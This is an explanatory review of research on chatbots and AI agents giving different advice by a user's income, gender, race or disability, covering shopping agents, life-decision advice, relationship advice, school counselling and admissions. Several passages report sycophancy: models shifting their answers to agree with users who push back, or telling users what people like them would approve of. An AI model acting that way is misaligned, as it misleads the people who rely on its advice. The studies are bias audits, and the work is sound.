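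When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set its estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who got only the second answer would not know that a direct flight was an option. Chen and colleagues also built a dashboard that let users see and correct the chatbot's estimates as they chatted. In a trial with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, it seemed to help users spot biased answers.

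Later work has weakened the evidence from the probes' accuracy. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same attributes with 92% to 98% accuracy by counting words and phrases in the conversations, without looking inside the model. The invented users' wording revealed their attributes, so the probes may have detected that wording rather than a picture of the user that the model had built from it. The Hawaii result is stronger evidence, because changing the numbers changed the answer. But that change was artificial, and the model may rarely shift that far in ordinary use.

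Real conversations give much weaker results. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on them, and even with only two equally common groups to tell apart, the best probe scored around 70 out of 100, where guessing would score about 50. They also asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess users' backgrounds from their conversations. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

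Models can probably infer who a user is more easily when the user fits a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) studied this problem in longer conversations. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces individual units inside a model that contribute to such guesses. In one example, a user says they love the gym and heavy weights, and the model fills in "Male" on a Wikipedia-style form. Because the form required a gender, the example cannot show how often models make such guesses unprompted. *DAIQ* (2025) warns that software that stores these guesses could build profiles that users cannot inspect or correct.

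### Shopping agents and wealthy users

Chatbots increasingly have access to much richer information about a user than the conversation contains. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do when they can look up their user's finances. The researchers, from Cisco's Foundation AI group and Carnegie Mellon University, ran about 325,000 trials with 13 models. Each agent had to recommend five options from a list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science. Users looking for a flight asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200. Their requests gave no hint of their wealth.

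The users were 32 invented people, all called Alex. Half were wealthy and half were struggling, and the two halves had the same mix of jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods. In the main test, the agents could look up these facts but weren't told to.

Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to the wealthy users. Across all four kinds of request, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gap that the researchers highlight, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. GPT-5.5 had gaps of $92 and $122. On average, the agents recommended flights that cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poorer ones than for a user they had no information about.

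A wealthy traveller may well prefer a more comfortable flight, so these gaps alone do not show that the agents served anyone badly. A gap is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest flight. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered those requests with flights averaging $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the request included a firm price limit, the gap was close to zero for most of the capable models.

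In another test, the agents had only the user's inbox of ten emails, including a tax notice that mentioned $847,000 in capital gains for a wealthy user or $31,400 in wages for a poorer one. Subject lines alone produced no significant gap. When agents could open just two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose the two about money, and its gap for flights was $175. With the whole inbox available, the gap fell to $91, perhaps because the other emails diluted the information about wealth.

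Blocking access to the financial part of the profile almost closed the gap for flights, but blocking other parts did not, and sometimes widened gaps. Without the user's employment details, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. Removing one sensitive fact from a profile may therefore do little if a stronger signal remains.

Choosing a doctoral programme comes closest to a major life decision. The agents tended to recommend higher-ranked programmes to wealthy users and fully funded ones to poorer users. For Claude Opus 4.8, the average difference in net cost was about $3,500 a year. Funding matters more to a student without savings, but that student can't decide whether a higher-ranked programme is worth the money if the agent never mentions it.

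Real users are rarely as clearly rich or poor as these invented ones, so the gaps may be smaller in practice. OpenAI also said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026).

### Why the advice changes

There are at least four possible explanations, and several may be true at once.

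The text that models are trained on associates groups with particular kinds of life. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to invent people from only a name or a group label. Given a label rather than a name, GPT-4o-mini made 38% of the Hispanic people lower-class, compared with 14% of the Black people and none of the white or Asian people. It made 92% of the Asian people software engineers and 64% of the Black people community organisers. Associations like these could easily affect career advice. But the models did not simply copy familiar patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made none of the people with Hispanic names heterosexual. Later training probably also shapes what models assume about people.

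A model may also fill in missing facts with the average for a group, which economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose it needs to estimate an advisee's savings. Let m be the average for the advisee's group, s the amount that the conversation itself suggests, and w the weight, between 0 and 1, that this evidence deserves. A sensible estimate is

savings = w × s + (1 − w) × m

If two advisees from different groups write the same thing, the model's estimates for them differ by (1 − w) × (m₁ − m₂). With group averages of $60,000 and $10,000, the difference is $40,000 for a vague request (w = 0.2) and $5,000 for a detailed one (w = 0.9).

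Models can behave as if they were doing this arithmetic without doing it explicitly. This explanation fits Adamczyk and colleagues' finding that detailed case descriptions shrink the gaps, and GPT-4o's assumption that women are poorer than men may be another example. It fits less well when the user has already supplied the relevant fact. Wealthy users had asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for the cheapest flight, so it did not need to guess their preference, although Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that it may have interpreted "cheapest" as the cheapest flight a wealthy person would accept.

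Another possible explanation is that models learn to say what someone like the user would approve of, because developers train them partly on people's ratings. Chen and colleagues mention earlier evidence of this tendency, called sycophancy, and of worse answers for users who seem less educated. In the political answers that Kearney and colleagues collected, women received more liberal answers and older people more conservative ones. Both patterns are consistent with sycophancy, though the topics of the women's earlier conversations offer a simpler explanation for the answers they received. Black users received more conservative answers than white users, the opposite of what American voting patterns would suggest, but this is weak evidence against sycophancy because most of the Black participants were from Africa.

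Finally, some of the variation is deliberate personalisation. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) points out that an instruction such as "buy me headphones" gives an agent too little to go on, so users have to describe themselves. Developers build memory and profiles for this purpose and train agents to use their available tools, which may be why the shopping agents looked up users' finances without being told to. Agents don't always use what they look up, however. GPT-5-nano read the financial information but had a gap of only $13 for flights.

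Several experiments could help to separate these explanations:

1. Researchers could audit the same model before and after its developers train it on people's ratings. A gap in the earlier version would point to the training text, and a gap that appeared only later would point to the ratings or other later training. OLMo 2 would suit this test because its developers publish versions from different stages. The earliest versions do not answer questions reliably, so researchers would have to compare the probabilities of fixed answers.
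2. They could run the follow-up audit for affordability in steps, matching the two advisees' finances one fact at a time. If the model is filling in averages, the gap should shrink with each fact that it would otherwise have had to guess.
3. They could have advisees state wishes that go against the stereotype. A model that aims to please should follow the wish. Priyanshu and colleagues partly tested this with their requests for the most comfortable option, which raised prices for both groups but left a gap between them.
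4. They could tell the model to ignore the user's background, which should switch off personalisation if the model understands what to ignore. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried such an instruction and found that it worked only for political questions.
5. They could remove the direction associated with SES from the model's internal numbers without changing the prompt. If the gap closed, the model was probably relying on an estimate of the user's SES. If it remained, the words were probably affecting the advice in some other way. Removing a random direction as well would show whether any disturbance of the numbers has the same effect.

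## ChatGPT's advice on life's big decisions, by income and background

Ngangoue and colleagues studied ChatGPT's advice on life decisions that are hard to revise later, including having a child, getting married and getting educated. They varied the socioeconomic backgrounds of the advisee and of the adviser ChatGPT was told to play, and examined how its advice changed.

In the reported results, ChatGPT's advice tended to be confirmatory for low-income advisees and disconfirming for high-income ones. Even when ChatGPT suggested the same choice to different people, it justified the choice differently.

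The abstract describes these results in words, without giving rates for each decision, the number of runs or the version of ChatGPT. It is therefore evidence for the direction of the pattern but not for its size. The wording would fit equally well with a strong pattern for education and none for marriage, or a moderate pattern for both. The researchers put the advisee's background in the prompt. Weeber and colleagues found that cues users state outright change answers more than other cues do, so people who only hint at their income may see smaller differences.

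Ngangoue and colleagues asked whether ChatGPT could broaden the advice that people get from friends and neighbours. In their results, it did so mainly for people with high incomes, while low-income advisees tended to get the advice their neighbours would have given anyway. The paper cites *The Effects of Social Networks on Employment and Inequality*, by Antoni Calvó-Armengol and Matthew Jackson, which presents a mathematical model of how relying on one's own circle can hold a group back. In that model, people hear about jobs from their contacts. If fewer members of a group have jobs at the start, its members have fewer employed contacts to hear from, so more of them give up looking for work and the group stays behind.

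### Which choices are established

Whether advice is confirmatory depends on what the advisee's group usually does, which is surprisingly hard to define for some decisions. Most Americans have married at least once by the age of 40, with or without a college degree. But graduates are more likely to marry and to stay married, and Black Americans marry less often than white Americans. If a group's established choice is what most of its members do, advice to stay single is disconfirming for both richer and poorer people. If it is what the group does more often than other groups, the same advice is confirmatory for poorer people.

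Military service is an even clearer example. Only a small minority of young Americans enlist, whatever their parents earn, so encouraging anyone to join is disconfirming by the first definition. By the second, it depends on which groups are over-represented. Men make up more than four-fifths of the US armed forces, and Black Americans make up a larger share of the enlisted ranks than of the population. Recruits come disproportionately from middle-income neighbourhoods, and the richest neighbourhoods supply fewer than their share. Advice that steered the poorest students towards the army would therefore match the popular picture of an army of the poor more closely than the recruitment figures.

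It is an open question whether ChatGPT pushes poorer students towards military enlistment or away from it. The abstract does not mention military service, although its list of decisions ends with "etc.", so it is not evidence of either.

### When identical advice confirms one choice and challenges another

ChatGPT may recommend different things to rich and poor people, but the main result could hold even if it doesn't.

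Suppose that most low-income students in some country skip university and most high-income students go. Suppose also that a chatbot recommends university to 40 of every 100 students in each group. The difference in recommendation rates is zero. Yet the chatbot supports the usual choice of the low-income students 60 times in 100, and that of the high-income students only 40 times. In general, if p is the rate at which the model recommends doing something, the rate at which it supports a group's usual choice is

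C = p, if most of the group does it

C = 1 − p, if most of the group does not

A researcher who compares only the two values of C would call the advice confirmatory for one group and disconfirming for the other, even though the model gave both groups the same advice. When both groups usually make the same choice, a difference in C always means a difference in p. The table shows the advice that would produce the reported pattern in three cases, using the majority definition and, for university, the invented country above.

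| Decision | Usual low-income choice | Usual high-income choice | Advice to low-income advisee | Advice to high-income advisee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | Skip it | Go | Skip it | Skip it |
| Marriage | Marry | Marry | Marry | Think again about marrying |
| Enlistment | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Think about joining |

General caution would be enough to explain the university case. A chatbot that urges everybody to think about debt and cheaper alternatives repeats what the poorer student has already heard but tells the richer one something new. The other two cases can be explained only if the model responds to the advisee's background. Most people would probably predict the opposite of the third result.

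The abstract fits a mixture of these cases. It describes advice that varies with background, but also mentions ChatGPT suggesting the same choice to different people. Prompting someone to reconsider is weaker than recommending the opposite. For example, ChatGPT could advise a surgeon's daughter to go to university and still ask whether she has thought about working for a year first.

Researchers can tell the cases apart by publishing p for each decision and group alongside C. The distinction affects what a developer should do. If the model is too cautious about university with everyone, hiding the advisee's income from it would change nothing. If it recommends marriage to poorer people but raises doubts about it with richer ones, hiding their income might remove the difference.

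### Different reasons for the same choice

The second result may matter even where the first does not hold. For example, a chatbot could advise two women to marry their partners, but tell the one on a low income that the couple will save on rent and can share a health insurance plan, and tell the other that marriage will deepen their commitment and help them grow. This example is invented, because the abstract gives no examples of the reasons.

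The reasons each woman hears still affect what she does next. The first heard financial reasons to marry, which would no longer hold if her partner lost his job. She might then postpone the wedding, although she might just as well have married him for the reasons the second woman heard. The second woman might never work out how marriage would affect her taxes.

The reasons a chatbot gives can also affect its later answers. If its first answer is about rent, its answer to "what else should I think about?" is more likely to be about money too. A small initial difference could grow over a long conversation, and a single-question test would miss it.

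Some tailoring of this kind is good advice. One way to tell tailoring from stereotyping is to ask whether each reason would also be true for the other advisee. Lower rent is worth more to the poorer woman, so it makes sense to stress it to her. But a low income doesn't make commitment less important, so there is no obvious reason to leave it out.

### Changing the adviser

Ngangoue and colleagues also varied the socioeconomic background of the adviser ChatGPT played. The main results in the abstract concern the advisee, and the abstract gives no separate effect for the adviser's background.

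The design can still answer an interesting question, namely whether the model imitates the homophilous advice of friends and neighbours. With two incomes for the advisee and two for the persona there are four combinations. Let C with two letters be the rate at which the model supports the usual choice of the advisee's group, where the first letter is the advisee's income (L for low, H for high) and the second is the persona's. The effect of matching the two is

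M = ½ × [(C_LL + C_HH) − (C_LH + C_HL)]

With invented rates of 0.70 and 0.55 for the matched pairs and 0.60 and 0.45 for the mixed ones, M is 0.10, so an adviser from the advisee's own background would support the usual choice 10 percentage points more often, on average, than one from a different background. If M were near zero, the persona might still change the advice, but sharing the advisee's background would not make the adviser more likely to support the usual choice.

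M would describe the model's imitation of a low-income or high-income adviser, and real people with those incomes may advise quite differently. Few users ask a chatbot to play a person of a certain class, but companies often give their chatbots a role in hidden instructions. Adamczyk and colleagues tested models only as a school counsellor. If personas change the advice much, results for one role may not apply to another.

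### Whether to leave a partner

Several other studies concern marriage and relationships, which people evidently ask about a lot. According to an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times described in November 2026, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those (about 7% of all conversations) are about relationships and other interpersonal problems. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the Times report. Anthropic's figures for Claude imply about 0.7%, but Anthropic counted only people who asked what they themselves should do, and the two companies probably defined their categories differently. Many of these conversations must also concern much smaller matters than a divorce.

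In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who treat a model as an authority on personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this kind of use rose between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The researchers found similar trends in 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people. The donors were often unaware that they used chatbots this way, and some were unhappy about it when they saw the analysis.

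On separation, models seem to lean towards staying, at least compared with strangers on the internet. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four models with the top comments on r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe their relationships and ask what to do. Its measure is a "leave ratio", which is higher the more the advice favours leaving. On posts where the commenters largely agreed with one another, the results were:

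| Source of advice | Leave ratio |
|---|---|
| Top Reddit comments | 0.87 |
| Gemini | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.37 |
| Ministral | 0.34 |

The models differed most from the forum on these posts, where one might expect the answer to be clearest. In one, a user described a manipulative older partner. The top comment opened with "Break up with him", while the models' replies raised similar concerns but were slower to tell the user what to do. Reddit is a doubtful standard, though, because commenters hear one side of the story, bear none of the consequences, and may vote for the bluntest answer.

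Cahyono and Subramanian (2025), in *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, took nearly the opposite view of good advice. They wrote 100 questions about five kinds of decision, including breaking up and having children, and had GPT-4o rate the answers. Their scoring rewarded answers that helped users to think for themselves and penalised those that presented one course of action as the only right one. Claude 3.5 Haiku received the lowest score on break-ups, 81%, partly because it told users to leave clearly abusive relationships, advice that could count as a success by the forum's standard. Cahyono and Subramanian took their standard from counselling, where a client usually has further sessions in which to reach a decision, so it is much less suited to a single conversation with someone in danger.

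Neither study varied the income, gender or race of the person asking. But a general lean towards advising people to stay would not affect everyone equally. It would give people without savings another reason to stay, on top of the strong one they already have, whereas people with savings can ignore the advice and rent a flat.

Cahyono and Subramanian also found a way advice could become confirmatory without any cue about the advisee's group. They followed up each answer with pressure from the user. When the user did not want to take the step and asked the model to agree, nearly all the models moved towards "no", and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat did so more than 70% of the time. Most also moved towards "yes" when the user wanted to go ahead, although o4-mini was the steadiest of the five overall. If people tend to already favour what those around them do, a model that agrees with the user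 would confirm each group's usual choice. An audit with identical requests would not detect this demand-side difference. Agreement with the user also cannot fully explain the main result from Ngangoue and colleagues, because it would produce confirmatory advice for high-income advisees as well.

The number of questions in the replies also varied by model. 42% of GPT-4o's replies contained no questions, whereas about half of o4-mini's contained six or more. Asking whether the user has somewhere to go reduces the need to guess from signs of income. These are all older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

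When users mentioned that they were autistic, chatbots gave them more cautious advice, such as skipping social events or avoiding romance, according to *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on research presented in April 2026. Some users felt both supported and infantilised by this advice. The study concerns disability, so it provides little evidence about the size of any effect of income, gender or race, but it shows that a model can discourage a whole class of people from a major part of life while sounding considerate.

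### Whose side the model takes

The evidence on gender mostly concerns who is right in a quarrel rather than whether to marry or separate, but a person who is told that their spouse is in the wrong may well think about leaving.

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, wrote 29 disagreements between married people, on subjects such as money, chores and sex. In one, a spouse wants the option to work, but the other insists that they stay at home with the children. The researchers filled in the spouses' names from lists of women's, men's and gender-neutral names, which gave 5,220 prompts. They then made 13 models choose which spouse was right. They used each pair of names in both orders, so Emma and Jack could each be the one who wanted to work, and the content of the dispute cannot explain why models side with one more often than the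 other.

Each answer scored −1 if the model sided with the first spouse named and 1 if it sided with the second. The bias towards women is then

B = S(man first, woman second) − S(woman first, man second)

where S is the average score for that order. B runs from −2 to 2, and the woman's share of the verdicts over both orders is ½ + B/4. All 13 models favoured women over men. For GPT-4o B was 0.386, so the woman won about 60% of the disputes. She won about 55% with the largest Llama 2 model, 68% with Llama 3 and 82% with text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model. People with gender-neutral names did better than men and worse than women.

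Levy and colleagues suggest that the models treat relationships as a female domain. When spouses with traditional roles disagreed, the models also tended to side with the one in the female role. This is some evidence against the worry that a chatbot will tell wives to obey their husbands, but it also means that a husband who asks for an impartial opinion may not get one.

The researchers also conclude that safety training reduces the bias, but their scores support this only weakly. Across the mixed pairings, the bias averaged 0.52 for the six models without reported safety training and 0.38 for the seven with it. Two early OpenAI models account for the whole difference, and the other four models in the first group average 0.33. Another limitation is that the models had to choose between the spouses. The researchers sometimes had to reword a prompt because a model refused to answer or preferred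 neither spouse, which is the sensible response in many quarrels.

*ELEPHANT* (2025), a later study, contains a hint of the same pattern. Models judged whether users who described a conflict were in the wrong. They appeared too ready to blame users whose posts contained words such as "wife" or "girlfriend", and too slow to blame those who wrote "husband". Most people who write about their wife are men, so this would fit a tendency to favour women. But the models were also too lenient when posts contained "mother", "roommate" or "rent", which suggests that they associate guilt with certain topics as well as with certain genders.

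*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which four models divided parenting time in a divorce case written by experts in Czech family law. The parents were called either Adam and Eve or Parent 1 and Parent 2, and the researchers varied which parent had one of nine risk factors, such as violence towards the partner or a plan to move away. Some models gave Eve markedly more time than Adam in comparable circumstances. This tendency was strongest in Claude Haiku 4.5 and weaker in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results are preliminary and come from a single case with one pair of names, which have biblical associations.

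Mothers already tend to have the children for more of the time after a separation, so such answers confirm what both parents would expect. They could discourage a father from leaving an unhappy marriage and make a mother overconfident about what a court will grant her. Whether the answers are at fault depends partly on the question. A father who asks how a court is likely to divide the time needs an accurate forecast, even if he thinks the courts are unfair. If he asks which arrangement would be best for his children, the fact that fathers usually get less time is a poor reason to suggest less for him.

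## Education and choice of college

*Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026), which reports a survey of more than 5,000 American students by the education company EAB, found that 46% used AI tools such as ChatGPT to look for a college, up from 26% in spring 2025. It also found that 18% had ruled out a college because of something in an AI-generated search result. Prothero (2026), who covered the survey for Education Week, notes that AI can be especially useful to students who cannot easily see a good counsellor. Almost a quarter of US schools had no counsellor in 2021–22, according to The Markup's *AI Chatbots Can Cushion the High School Counselor Shortage* (2025). California had one for every 464 students in 2022–23, while the counsellors' professional association recommends one for every 250.

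According to Washington Monthly, sociologists at Northwestern University found that Google searches also returned lower-quality college results, on average, for students from lower-income zip codes.

### Rating students as a school counsellor

Adamczyk and colleagues had six models play a school counsellor and sent them 243,000 requests based on 900 short descriptions of students. The answers differed most clearly by class. When the description contained only a group label, low-income students scored 0.59 points below the control ("a student") in graduation planning and affluent students scored 0.39 above it, a difference of 0.98 points on a scale from 1 to 4. In college counselling, the difference was 0.89 points (0.42 below and 0.47 above).

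Each of these scores averages three questions, most of which did not ask for advice. In college counselling, one question asked what the student should do after school, with answers ranging from joining the workforce to attending a good university. The other two asked about the student's potential and future trajectory, with trajectories ranging from the service industry to a professional career. The graduation planning questions covered trajectory, potential and the likelihood of success, but not where to study, so the large gap there is mainly a gap in expectations. A model's lower ratings of low-income students may be accurate on average, but a counsellor who acted on them would recommend less to a student who could do more.

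In Adamczyk's study, the models' ratings favoured the usual path of each group, which was work for the poorer student and university for the richer one. Ngangoue and colleagues found, by contrast, that ChatGPT tended to question the usual choices of high-income advisees. The tasks in the two studies differed. Adamczyk's models had to judge a student described in a file by answering with one of four letters, so they could not raise doubts about an option while still recommending it.

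The results by race were mixed. In college counselling where students were identified only by a label, African American girls scored 0.37 above the control and Asian girls 0.36 above it. Hispanic boys scored 0.36 below it on questions about extracurricular activities and 0.28 below it on questions about whether they belonged in a gifted programme. The higher scores for African American girls contrast with the low expectations researchers have found among human teachers, so the models were not simply reproducing human prejudice. Adamczyk and colleagues suspect that training meant to reduce prejudice overcorrected.

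A second pattern fits that suspicion. When the description called a student inconsistent and sometimes disengaged but gave no grades, nearly every labelled group scored higher than the control. African American boys scored 0.56 higher on the gifted programme. The label may have led the models to treat the unflattering description as less reliable, or the behaviour as more excusable.

Across the six models combined, 14.7% of comparisons showed a significant gap, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.2 had a significant overall gap for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Relative to the control, Grok 4.1 Fast rated low-income and working-class students lowest and affluent students highest. Two students with the same file could therefore get quite different treatment if their schools bought different software.

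### What grades and attendance change

Adding concrete grades and attendance to the prompt cut the average gap (ignoring its direction) from 0.19 points to 0.07. The drop was largest for class, from 0.31 when the prompt gave only the class label to 0.08 when it also gave an average school record. For race, the gap fell from 0.15 to 0.06. This is what one would expect if the models fill in missing facts with group averages, because a school record leaves fewer facts to fill in.

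Some of the remaining 0.07 may be chance. Each gap compares two averages of 180 answers (ten descriptions, three questions and six models). If single answers varied with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, which is an assumed figure, the average gap from chance alone would be about

0.8 × 0.6 × √(2/180) ≈ 0.05

With a full school record, the models may have treated most groups almost alike. The one clear exception was DeepSeek Reasoner, which still rated the labelled students a mean of 0.29 points above the control when the record was average.

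Facts about a student can also reverse a gap. The models rated whether a student's difficulties came from a lack of effort or from outside circumstances. When given vague praise and no grades, they attributed the difficulties more to lack of effort for working-class students than for the control, by 0.23 points. When given average grades and attendance, they attributed them more to outside circumstances for working-class students, by 0.29 points. The ratings for students from immigrant families changed in the same way.

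Information also seems to help when users describe themselves. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) added a line to users' questions stating their gender, race or SES, and in some versions their occupation. Stating the occupation generally reduced the differences between groups in the answers. But the study also examined the models' internal numbers and concluded that visible answers understate the associations the models have learned. A student who supplies a transcript may get fairer advice from a model whose assumptions about low-income students have not changed, and those assumptions could affect its answer to the next vague question.

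### Which universities the models suggest

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses requests written as if by a student in the last year of a first degree. Each request states the student's gender, nationality and "financial background" and asks for three master's programmes with a good chance of acceptance. The researchers combined three genders, three economic classes and 40 nationalities into 360 profiles, and sent each one ten times to three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

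They scored the prestige of each suggestion from its place in the QS World University Rankings:

reputation = (1200 − rank) / 1199

The top university scores 1, and any university that is unranked or below 1,200th place scores 0. All three models suggested more prestigious universities to students who called themselves high-class.

| Model | Reputation, high-class student | Reputation, low-class student |
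|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Gemma | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Mistral's scores correspond to ranks of about 44 and 514. A few unranked universities can pull an average down a long way, so the second figure is not a typical rank. When the request stated only the student's class, Mistral most often suggested Stanford for high-class students and the University of Texas at Austin, a well-known university, for low-class ones.

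The request was for universities likely to accept the student, but it included no grades, so the models may have assumed that poorer students had weaker ones. They may also have left out expensive universities. Shailya and colleagues object that many leading universities offer scholarships, and a student who never hears of a university will not look into its funding. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

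### A measure of cost that ignores cost

To judge whether students could realistically attend the suggested universities, Shailya and colleagues calculated an accessibility score:

accessibility = e^(−λd)

Here d is the distance in kilometres between the capitals of the student's country and the university's country, and λ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The researchers set λ to 0.0001 for high-class students, 0.0005 for middle-class students and 0.001 for low-class students.

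The formula leaves out tuition, living costs, scholarships and visas. Any university in the student's own country scores a perfect 1, even a private American one that charges an American student tens of thousands of dollars a year. A public university in Germany, where most students pay little or no tuition, scores close to zero for a low-class student from India. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that the formula does not reflect real financial or visa barriers, but defend distance as a usable substitute where better data are lacking.

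The formula also assumes much of the class difference it is supposed to measure. New Delhi is about 6,700 km from London, so the same British university scores about 0.51 for a high-class Indian student, 0.035 for a middle-class one and 0.001 for a low-class one. The researchers' own target for middle-class students at 6,000 to 8,000 km was a score between 0.2 and 0.6, well above the 0.035 that the formula gives.

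The published scores do not fit the formula either. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a high-class student's score can't fall below about e^(−2), or 0.135. Gemma's reported average for these students is 0.125, which is below that minimum. Mistral's is 0.150, which is possible only if its suggestions were about 19,000 km from home on average. Yet all three models mostly recommended universities in the United States and Britain, and many of the students came from Europe and North America. The researchers must have calculated something other than the formula they printed, so the accessibility scores are best set aside.

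The difference in prestige doesn't depend on that formula, and it is reasonable evidence that these three models suggested less prestigious universities to students who said they were poor and gave no grades. The models date from 2024, and much larger ones may behave differently. The study cannot show whether the suggestions suited the students' budgets.

### What to study

Shailya and colleagues found that the models suggested engineering and computer science more often to men, and social sciences and development studies more often to women. The models suggested gender studies and social work far more often to transgender students than to others. When the request said that the student had an excellent record in engineering, the models still made many suggestions in social policy to women and transgender students.

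The difference between men and women was smaller when the request mentioned gender alone. Mistral most often suggested computer science to both, while Llama most often suggested computer science to men and data science to women. For transgender students, Mistral most often suggested social work, and the other two models most often suggested gender studies. Suggesting gender studies reflects a much cruder stereotype, since being transgender doesn't indicate an interest in studying gender any more than being a man does.

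Two older studies of ChatGPT found similar patterns. Due, Das and Andersen (2024), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked it to list things that a child with a typical girl's or boy's name could become. The balance between STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and others differed widely with the name. ChatGPT also generally made fewer STEM suggestions in Danish, Spanish and Indian settings than in English ones.

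*Dissecting Bias of ChatGPT in College Major Recommendations* (Zheng, 2024), a single-author study from a Texas high school, asked GPT-3.5 to recommend ten college majors for students with stated test scores. It reports that disadvantaged students were 30% less likely than others to get a STEM recommendation, and that an average Asian student was three times as likely to get one as an average African American student. Because the requests included test scores, missing grades cannot easily explain these gaps.

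The percentages compare scores rather than chances. Zheng gave a STEM major ten points for first place in the list, nine for second and so on down to one for tenth, then divided the total by ten. Five STEM majors therefore score 4.0 if they fill the top half of the list and 1.5 if they fill the bottom half. A 30% lower score could mean fewer STEM majors or the same majors in lower places. Position matters more to a student who reads only the first few suggestions than to one who considers all ten.

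Zheng also measured how much the lists overlapped, dividing the number of majors that two lists shared by the number of different majors across both. For students with middling test scores, the overlap between lists for disadvantaged students and lists for students with no stated status was 0.32, or about five shared majors in ten. For students described as not disadvantaged, it was 0.28. Stating that a student was not disadvantaged changed the list at least as much as stating that the student was disadvantaged, so much of the change may come from adding any detail at all, or from chance.

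### Admissions officers that favour poorer applicants

When models decide whom to admit, low SES can become an advantage. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small open models act as admissions committee members at 60 American colleges. They invented 30,000 applicants, using published statistics to make grades, test scores and activities vary realistically with family income. Each file also contained four signs of SES: the applicant's ZIP code, whether their high school was public or private, whether they qualified for an application fee waiver, and whether they would be the first in their family to attend college.

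Llama 3.1 rejected nearly every applicant when it had to answer with only a decision. For the other three models, the table gives the odds ratios for admission between applicants with similar academic records. The first figure in each cell comes from prompts that gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, and the second from prompts that gave the exact rate.

| Feature of the applicant | Gemma 2 | Mistral | Qwen 2 |
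|---|---|---|---|
| First in family to attend college | 1.89 / 3.12 | 5.75 / 5.97 | 10.30 / 6.96 |
| Qualifies for a fee waiver | 2.25 / 4.15 | 2.04 / 2.42 | 1.86 / 1.59 |
| One fifth higher in academic ranking | 2.73 / 2.79 | 2.94 / 2.72 | 2.45 / 2.85 |

For Qwen, being the first in the family to attend college could count as much as a rise of about two and a half quintiles in academic ranking. At the most selective colleges, Gemma admitted 27% of the lowest-SES applicants in the top academic quintile when given the exact acceptance rate, more than four times the share it admitted of the highest-SES applicants in the same quintile.

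The preference applied only to some signs of poverty. The models favoured applicants with a fee waiver or first-generation status, categories that American colleges use to recognise disadvantage. They did not favour applicants from poor neighbourhoods, which are a less direct sign. Each step up to a richer fifth of ZIP codes raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and attending a private school also helped slightly. An applicant whose parents earn little but who fits neither category could therefore have slightly lower odds of admission, while a classmate with a fee waiver would have much higher odds.

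Nghiem and colleagues then asked for a short explanation with each decision. Llama began to admit applicants at plausible rates, which suggests that its earlier rejections had little to do with the applicants. In the other three models, the advantage of first-generation applicants shrank, but the advantage of fee-waiver applicants grew in Gemma and Qwen and shrank in Mistral. First-generation status appeared in 67% of the explanations and the ZIP code in only 5%.

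More recent models also tend to favour disadvantaged groups when they evaluate people. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that influenced seven models' decisions but rarely appeared in their stated reasons. In hiring, several models favoured women or candidates whose details suggested they were Black by about three to five percentage points.

### A simulated application season

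The third kind of role is a mentor who helps the student apply. Dai and Liu (2026), in *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, simulated 90 Chinese college applicants, with a DeepSeek model playing every part. They took the family backgrounds from a national household survey and split the applicants equally between low, middle and high SES. Each applicant ranked eight programmes from a list of 414 and got the first of their eight choices whose cutoff their exam rank met, or no place if none qualified.

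The applicants wrote their lists alone and then revised them after each new source of advice:

| Stage | Low-SES applicants admitted | High-SES applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90% | 93% |
| After a parent and a teacher | 77% | 100% |
| After 20 news and social media items | 80% | 100% |
| After a mentor who knew past admission ranks | 97% | 100% |

The parents knew the family's income and had hopes for their child, while the teacher knew roughly what rank each programme had required in the past. After hearing from both, low-SES applicants moved towards cheap public programmes close to home, but those with low scores could get into few of them.

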